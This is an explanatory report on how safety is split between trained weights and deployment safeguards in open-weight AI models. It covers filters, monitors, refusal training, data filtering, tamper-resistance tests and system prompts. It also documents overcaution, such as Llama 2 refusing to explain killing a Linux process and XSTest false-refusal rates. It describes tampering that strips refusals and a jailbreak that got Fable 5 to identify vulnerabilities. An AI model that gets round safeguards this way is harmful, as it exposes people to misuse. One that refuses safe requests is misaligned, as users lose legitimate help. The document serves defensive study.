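# Dividing safety work between weights and deployment in open-weight AI releases

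## What an open-weight release hands over and what it leaves behind

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, which makes "open-weight" a more accurate label than "open source". None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the recipe for its training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

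A company that keeps its model closed controls who runs it and can put filters, account checks and instructions around it. Once the company publishes the weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use those protections. Safety work on an open-weight model therefore divides into two kinds. A weight-level safeguard, such as a trained tendency to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, comes from training and is present wherever the unmodified weights run. A deployment-level safeguard is anything outside the weights that makes use safer, such as a filter that checks answers before a user sees them. The developer (the organisation that trains the model and publishes its weights) controls the training, while the deployer (whoever runs the model, for themselves or in a product) controls what surrounds it.

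The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on a general capability index. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

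### One request through a closed service

When the developer of a closed model runs a chat product, requests come from accounts with histories. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company warns or closes accounts that break its rules and tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. OpenAI gives higher-risk accounts a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

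An input filter comes next. A filter is a program, often a smaller AI model, that checks text or images and blocks or flags whatever a policy forbids. A filter that is a separate model labeling requests or answers as allowed or not allowed is usually called a guard model. OpenAI's image generator is a clear example of input filtering. A monitor checks all incoming text and images and stops generation if any of them violates policy. Anthropic runs several such classifiers at once, each to detect one kind of harm.

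The service also places a system prompt before the conversation. This text, normally written by the deployer, tells the model how to behave, and it can change during the conversation. If a classifier suspects that a user is trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's software can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. Also, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, the company largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site.

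The model then responds, and may refuse because of its training. If it goes ahead and the task calls for an action, such as running code or sending a message, a software harness carries it out. The harness also gives the model tools and limits what its actions can affect. It might, for example, stop the model from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. For its Astra models, OpenAI adds classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and halt work that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues.

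An output filter checks the answer on its way back to the user. If the input or output is blocked, the user may still get a response, because on some topics Anthropic passes Fable 5's flagged queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Monitoring continues after the conversation ends. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries account by account, which can expose an influence campaign whose individual messages all look harmless.

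Much of what makes a hosted AI service safe sits outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted cyberdefenders, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone reading safety scores therefore has to ask whether the tester measured the model alone or the model with its safeguards. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its tests with challenging prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on the model alone, but it kept the live service's protections for under-18s in place when testing those. Only results for the model alone would show a downloader what to expect from a set of weights.

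### What travels with the download

A download includes very little of that path. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) covers the weights and parameters, configuration files, code for training and running the model, and documentation. Account checks and monitoring are not on the list because they are services that someone has to operate.

The chat template is one small item that does come with the weights. A chat model reads a conversation as a single stretch of text, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The template turns a list of messages into that text, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* illustrates. Software from Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing weights, stores the template with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and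 Customizing Your Chat Templates*. The template therefore comes with the model by default. This matters for safety because a model trained to follow a system prompt must be able to tell which text is the system prompt.

Some releases include other components. A developer may suggest a system prompt, which the deployer can delete or rewrite. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), but such tools do not by themselves restrict what agents can access. A guard model may be available as a separate release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes open-weight models that classify content against a policy the deployer supplies, so the deployer still has to write the policy, connect the guard and decide what happens to flagged content. For OpenAI's general-purpose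 open-weight models, the *gpt-oss model card* warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into the company's own products.

A few safeguards depend on both the weights and the service around them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter boundaries when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and to refuse more when the service has flagged the user as high-risk. The behaviour is in the weights, but the age estimate and the flag come from the service. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, but if a developer published weights trained in this way, a deployer would receive the behaviour without the signals that trigger it, and would have to build a substitute or leave the safeguard unused.

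### The same weights in four settings

The developer can run published weights in its own service, where they may have all the layers described above. A third-party host can run them on its own servers and sell access to them. A business can build them into a product, such as a customer-service assistant, and a private person can run them on a home computer. The table shows who controls each safeguard. It assumes that the business in the third column runs the weights itself. If the business buys access from a host, the host's controls also apply.

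| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Company's product | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the weights | Developer | Developer, unless the host alters the weights | Developer, unless the company alters them | Developer, unless the user alters them |
| Account checks | Developer | Host | Company | Nobody |
| System prompt | Developer | Host's customer | Company | User |
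| Input and output filters | Developer | Host, its customer, or both | Company | User |
| Harness and its limits | Developer | Usually the customer | Company | User |
| Monitoring across accounts | Developer | Host | Company | Nobody |
| Choice of model version | Developer | Host | Company | User |

Companies that host open-weight models have more power than the word "open" suggests. Baseten, one such company, announced in its *Model API Deprecation Notice (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* that requests to three older models would return an error from 6 March, and pointed customers to Kimi K2.5. It also offered to keep running the old weights for anyone who asked. A host can also screen traffic, but it cannot see how a customer's product uses the answers. NVIDIA, which documents Kimi K2.5 for customers of its own interface, leaves that to them, stating that building the model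 into a system requires additional testing with data from the specific use.

On a private machine, one person handles every row but the first, or nobody does. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor, and shows that cost keeps many people from running them. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, took at least eight data-centre chips even in compressed form, or about $200,000 before the price of the servers. Cost is a barrier for the largest models, but people can rent the hardware, and smaller models soon reach the same capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already ran on a personal computer when Solaiman and colleagues wrote.

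### No recall, and no guaranteed repair

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and on 1 July it restored general access to Fable 5. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but the fix reached everyone who returned to Fable 5.

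The developer of an open-weight model cannot take any of the steps in that sequence. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run and share it. OpenAI writes that after releasing its gpt-oss models, it cannot add mitigations or revoke access. A developer can still slow the spread by halting downloads, or publish a safer replacement and hope that people switch to it. These steps are worth taking, but they do not change the copies people already have. Anthropic's tests during the Fable 5 episode included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series. It could find the same vulnerabilities that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found, and an order to Anthropic could not have restricted it.

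Repairs present the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a developer cannot make anyone install a fix. According to the change log in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on 29 January 2026 the company removed the model's default system prompt because it might confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour, and corrected an error in the chat template. Deployers who had already downloaded the files kept the old prompt and the faulty template until they downloaded the updated files. People also copy whole repositories under their own names, and those copies do not change when the original does.

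Being unable to recall published weights also affects how strict a developer can reasonably make a model. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it can loosen them later as it learns which blocks were unnecessary. A model with published weights that is too cautious or too permissive stays that way in every copy that nobody updates.

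### Accidents and misuse

Whether a missing or removable safeguard matters depends on who would be harmed and whether anyone intends the harm. Accidents happen without such intent, as when a badly configured assistant gives a bad answer to a person in distress, or an agent deletes files its user wanted to keep. In misuse, someone intends harm and tries to get past the safeguards. OpenAI plans for both in its cybersecurity work, with one set of protections against malicious users and another against harmful actions a model takes when no user is malicious.

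A safeguard that anyone could remove can still work well against accidents, because hardly anyone is trying to remove it. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. Deployers are more likely to leave out a safeguard than to remove one. A small company, for example, may never write a careful system prompt or learn that a suitable guard model exists. Preventing accidents therefore depends mainly on how the model behaves when a deployer has added nothing, and on how easy it is to add the right safeguards.

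Someone who intends to misuse a model and runs it on their own machine controls the system prompt, the filters and the harness, and will switch off whatever gets in the way. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, rates safeguards shipped beside the weights as trivial to disable, but useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers. Against a determined attacker on a private machine, only the safeguards in the weights remain, and the attacker can try to remove those too by tampering, which means further training or editing that weakens them. The capabilities available to such an attacker are already dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases that had not yet received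 them, at roughly $1,000 each.

A guard model can thus work well for the many people who would leave it in place and be close to worthless against those who would remove it. A developer who asks only whether a safeguard can be removed will undervalue it. The developer has to decide which safety functions to build into the weights because it cannot count on anyone downstream to supply them, and which to leave to deployers, who know their users and can correct a mistake the same day.

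## Safety trained into the weights

A developer has two main ways to make published weights safer. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its behavior, or filter certain knowledge out of the training data, which changes its capabilities. Refusal training is standard practice but easy to undo. Data filtering is harder to undo, but it covers fewer dangers, and a user can get around it by supplying the missing information.

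### Teaching a model to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At this stage, the model continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary pretrained model the openings of harmful texts, and it wrote harmful continuations for 44% of them.

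Refusal training comes later, usually in two stages. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages as the industry standard. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations that pair harmful requests with polite refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Each example shifts the weights slightly to make its reply more probable. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, people rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can mark down needless refusals as well as harmful answers, so this stage can teach finer distinctions than the fixed examples do.

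Neither stage deletes what the model learned in pretraining. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin still has whatever it learned about toxins. As Maini and colleagues put it, "alignment is not unlearning". Anyone who can change the weights can therefore remove the refusals with a small amount of further training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Under the most effective attack, every model's harmfulness score was above 0.74.

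### Losing refusals by accident

Many deployers fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, which can make the models less safe even when the deployers don't intend to change how they handle dangerous requests. Maini and colleagues took a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had been through ordinary refusal training and fine-tuned it on school maths problems. Its unsafe rate, the share of test requests that get an answer judged unsafe, nearly quadrupled to 38.8%. Earlier research that they cite suggests this happens because refusal training may alter little more than the first few words of an answer. A company that fine-tunes a model this way could easily miss the damage, because its tests would measure maths.

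Routine changes other than fine-tuning also carry this risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists model merging and quantization among the modifications that can impair safety. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, and people use it to fit a large model onto a home computer.

*Safety Pretraining* aims to make good behaviour less fragile by starting in pretraining. Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to put the facts in context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles explaining why such requests are wrong. They also scattered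 a special marker through the remaining harmful text so that the model would learn to tell it apart from other text. All the models then received the same kind of refusal training and the same maths fine-tuning. The table gives their unsafe rates after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Unsafe rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
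| With harmful pages rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harm markers added | 8.4% |

Surprisingly, removing everything harmful (second row) made the model slightly worse, probably because its training data contained none of the kind of material it later had to decline. The markers in the last row were designed to work with a text-generation method that drops the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a marker. That method is a deployment-level safeguard, so a deployer who runs the model with ordinary software would lose whatever part of the gain comes from it.

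The paper is inconsistent about false refusals (refusals of requests that were safe to answer). Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none. General ability held up on standard benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that adding synthetic text during pretraining improves a model's behaviour, complements later safety training and barely affects general ability.

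None of this stops a determined attacker. Other researchers tested variants of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. The method is useful for protecting deployers who fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. They reasoned that an attacker would find it much harder to bring out knowledge the model had never learned. They tested the idea on biology relevant to biological weapons, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

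The filter has two stages. A simple program first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. More than 90% of documents contain few enough of these terms to go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which predicts whether the text is about the unwanted topic or only mentions a pathogen in passing. Because the word search takes little computation and handles most of the documents, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

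O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens to compare two levels of filtering. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in a shorter final phase, where it removed about half as many documents as the strong filter. Both filters therefore removed a good deal of harmless science.

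WMDP-Bio, the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

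The main result is that the filtered models resisted tampering better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by counting the steps of further training needed to undo a safeguard, where one step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topics, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The filtered models were vulnerable, however, to attacks that manipulate a model's internal signals directly, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions.

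Running 10,000 steps costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the dataset to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP tests and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody yet knows how much protection this obstacle gives, because an attacker may not need a dataset of that quality, and for some topics a good one may already exist.

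### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the summary. This matters because many deployers now connect models to search tools that fetch documents automatically.

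The seriousness of the gap depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could search for it without the model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows the field may also be better at finding and combining material than one that does not. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models. If they are right, a filtered model connected to the web would still be less useful than an unfiltered one, so filtering would keep some of its value.

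Circuit breaking, a form of training applied after pretraining, partly fills the gap by scrambling a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models with this safeguard failed the biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering made the models more resistant to several other attacks, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

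Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can be abusive without any special knowledge, which would explain why training on only the safest text backfired in *Safety Pretraining*. Casper and colleagues view the research so far similarly, and add that filtering out narrower scientific topics has worked less well than filtering out whole fields. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Cybersecurity may be even harder to filter, since much of what a defender needs to know is also useful to an attacker.

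### Stronger filters and larger models

Three studies from 2026 tested the limits of filtering. All used fairly small models or stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so their results are better evidence of trends than of the safety of any current release.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because small models can learn enough of it to measure. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced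 the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not of more distant subjects.

The same study found that filtering can help or harm refusal training. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with individual medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters crudely may therefore end up with a model that is bad at telling what to refuse.

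*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by inserting a step, after every 50 steps of pretraining, that made the model worse at predicting medical text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a similar idea, adding false biology documents to the training data, and found no convincing benefit. The newer method worked better. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The advantage grew with model size, and was only threefold in the smallest model.

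However, the attacker's requirement rose only from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, which is still about one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining. This 20-fold increase can't be applied to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues measured how long a model kept failing questions about the filtered topic, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. In longer attacks, the advantage over word-level filtering disappeared on medical questions.

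Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which researchers use in biotechnology and train on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely changed their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with model size. However, further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case they tested, a model with three billion parameters, this took $47 to $79 of computing time.

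Larger models took more computation to restore. Going from 650 million to three billion parameters raised the computation needed three- to sixfold, roughly in proportion to size. That growth is probably too slow to offset falling costs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* measures tamper resistance by the cost of breaking it, which falls every year as hardware and training methods improve. If the cost of a given result keeps falling about fourfold a year, a safeguard must cost about $700,000 to break today to still cost at least $10,000 to break in three years. The post concludes that resistance would have to grow faster than model size, or safeguards would have to become far better than the current best. The fourfold rate is uncertain, but even if costs fall much more slowly, filtering only gives time to put other defences in place.

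### Why claims of tamper resistance are hard to check

Some developers of safeguards have tried to train models to resist tampering. The best-known method, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), first pushes the model's internal representation of a dangerous topic towards random noise. It then simulates attempts to restore the knowledge and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. In the original tests, which included 28 attacks, the method appeared to withstand up to 5,000 steps of further training, though one kind of fine-tuning largely broke it.

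Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the published model. They ran each attack five times with the same code and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. In each attack's most successful run, the model scored above 60% on dangerous biology questions, close to its score before it had any protection. The original figures were accurate, but they came from runs whose seeds happened to produce weak attacks. Another defence also failed in some runs when Qi and colleagues shuffled the attack's training data, and small changes to the software or settings made attacks on both defences more reliable.

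The format of the test also affected the results. An early version of the protected model scored about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, it scored above 45%, so the model still had much of the knowledge. A corrected version fixed this, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on school maths fell from 74% to below 5%. It also gave harmful answers to 19% of requests on a general safety test, up from 4%, which suggests the new safeguard damaged the model's ordinary refusals.

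These failures show that a single number, such as "5,000 steps", means little without a description of the attacker, though they do not show that tamper resistance is impossible. Qi and colleagues compare such a number to the rating of a safe, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes but does not cover other tools or a longer attempt. Open weights are harder to test than a safe because an attacker can change the model in any way and try as often as they like.

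Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often reported that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but as of March 2026 outside testers could still confirm only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. The 10,000-step result for *Deep Ignorance* also came from the team that built the models, so it should be replicated independently. However, there is more reason to expect filtering to last than methods that try to hide knowledge the model already has.

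Better tests are appearing. *TamperBench* searches over many settings for each attack instead of relying on one, which partly addresses the problem Qi and colleagues found. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after, and combines the results into one score. Developers have been slow to use such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

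### The price of putting safety in the weights

Safety trained into the weights is the same for every user. A school that runs a model for children and a laboratory that studies infectious disease download the same file, and the developer has to choose a level of caution before knowing about either. Filtering makes it especially hard to set different levels of caution for related subjects. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse questions on one and answer them on the other.

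A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is a weakness of filtering but can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only. A laboratory running filtered open weights could do the same with its own reference library, though there is no such simple remedy for a model trained to refuse. The filtered model would still lack some of the fluency that comes from learning a subject in depth, but the laboratory would not need a different model.

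A deployer who meets too many false refusals can try to reduce them with a system prompt. If that fails, the deployer usually has to fine-tune the model or download a version whose weights someone else has altered. Fine-tuning can weaken the useful refusals along with the needless ones. The ready-made versions are worse. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models are in circulation with their safeguards deliberately disabled. Excessive caution in the weights may therefore leave some users with less protection than a more moderate policy would.

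Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a developer cannot patch the copies people already have. The larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. An error in a pretraining filter is even harder to correct, because it may be discovered only after a long training run, and fixing it can mean retraining the model from scratch.

These drawbacks are a reason to train only a few safety behaviors into the weights and to choose them carefully. Good candidates are refusals that hardly any deployer has reason to remove, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. Rules that vary between products, such as whether to discuss medication doses, are poor candidates. Even refusals of the first kind, if learned in chat, do not always carry over when a model acts through tools.

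### Protection for people who add nothing

Qi and colleagues distinguish between preventing any attacker from removing a safeguard and preventing an average user from losing it by accident. Current weight-level safeguards do badly at the first but better at the second. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models gained no knowledge of the filtered topics, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The models in *Safety Pretraining* also kept most of their caution after learning maths.

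This second standard matters most for deployers who add no safeguards of their own, since the training is their only protection. To measure that protection, developers should test the weights with no system prompt or filters, and then again after harmless fine-tuning, because many of these deployers will run the model in these ways.

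## How much a system prompt changes

A system prompt is the easiest safeguard for a deployer to add, since it takes a few minutes to write and needs no training. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because a safety prompt usually makes a model refuse more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones. Most of the evidence suggests that a prompt adjusts how cautious a model is, while the weights largely determine how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. The clearest exception is a model that had almost no safety training.

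### The first safety prompts

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a long default system prompt, which *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reprints. In it, Meta described the model as a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant", ruled out "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and asked for unbiased and positive answers, and for an explanation whenever a question made no sense. Meta did not present the prompt as complete protection. *Llama 2* (2023) advises anyone building on the chat model to do safety testing and tuning for their own application first.

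In September 2023, the French company Mistral released a chat version of its Mistral 7B model. After researchers showed the company that it gave unsafe answers, Mistral said the model was intentionally unmoderated and offered an optional safety prompt for deployers who wanted more caution. The prompt is four short sentences, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report in *Mistral 7B* that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test.

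The prompt made the model slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability marked out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58, and Llama 2's longer prompt lowered it to 6.38. Jiang and colleagues also asked both companies' models how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. With its own safety prompt, Llama 2 refused, saying that harming processes is unethical. Without system prompts, both models answered correctly.

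*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem. The researchers wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by only a few words. Three of them labelled the models' answers by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each model refused outright.

| Model and system prompt | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused |
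|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, Meta's default prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% |
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral's safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |

The system prompt did more harm than good for Llama 2. The model already refused nearly every unsafe question, so the prompt raised that rate by only two percentage points, while it raised false refusals by 24 points. Mistral 7B had much more room to improve, and its prompt greatly increased refusals of unsafe questions with a moderate increase in false refusals. It still answered seven unsafe questions in full, so the perfect score on Mistral's own 175 requests did not carry over to a different set.

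Both prompts also worked unevenly. With its safety prompt, Mistral 7B refused to argue for discrimination against Romani people but agreed to do so against disabled people. Llama 2 could explain why Hitler invaded Poland, but with the default prompt it would not engage with any question that mentioned Hitler. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to react to particular words, such as "kill", rather than to whole sentences. If so, a general reminder to be safe would strengthen that reaction without correcting it.

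Meta dropped the default prompt after an early version of this research and other criticism. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's advice for its later Llama 4 models, has the opposite aim of reducing false refusals and "preachy" language. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* likewise marks the old setting as deprecated and recommends a separate moderation service with categories and thresholds that customers can adjust.

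### Separating judgement from caution

A model that starts refusing more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may have become more willing to refuse anything doubtful. The refusal rate on unsafe requests alone doesn't show which has happened. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain yes-or-no judgements, can separate the two by comparing refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of safe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the theory to system prompts.

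The method needs two numbers. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA, for "false alarms", is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two quantities follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

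The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is discriminability, or how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. It is zero for a model that refuses both equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, or how readily the model refuses overall. Lowering c alone makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds, so it answers fewer unsafe requests but wrongly refuses more safe ones. A higher d′ makes it possible to reduce both errors.

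Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open-weight models and three closed ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear ones, relying on evidence or offering safe partial help. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. A vague refusal prompt might read "Be safety-first when responding". An explicit one specified what to refuse, and the clearest also specified what to do in doubtful cases.

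Every open-weight model received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every system prompt, so different requests could not have caused a change in a model's refusals. The next table shows how much each factor affected the two quantities, measured by partial eta squared. This runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

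| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Which family of prompt | .080 | .286 |
| How clear the prompt is | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The choice of prompt affected c much more than d′. Refusal prompts produced the lowest average c (.302) and answer prompts the highest (.553), and all 13 models shifted in the same direction between the two. Differences in d′ were small and varied from model to model. For example, d′ averaged 2.46 with answer prompts and 2.25 with prompts about evidence.

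Clearer instructions did not make models better at telling which requests to refuse. As prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback, average c fell from .506 to .435 to .363, meaning models refused more readily, while d′, which measures discrimination, barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A deployer who replaces a vague line about safety with carefully written rules can expect more refusals, but not necessarily better-chosen ones.

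The choice of model had the largest effect on both quantities. Among the open-weight models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02, and size did not predict it well. Gemma 4 12B scored 2.82, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.29. The lowest score came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further to reason step by step. That training may have weakened its refusals, as maths fine-tuning did in Maini and colleagues' models. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth cut off the answers at 512 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it refuses.

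### What a change of criterion costs

To show what these numbers mean for users, we can solve the formulas for the refusal rates, which gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Suppose a model's d′ is 2.4, close to the average in the study, and its deployer replaces an answer prompt with a refusal prompt. The first two rows below show the effect. The third row shows a model with better discrimination at the same criterion.

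| d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | .553 | 74% | 4.0% |
| 2.4 | .302 | 82% | 6.7% |
| 3.4 | .302 | 92% | 2.3% |

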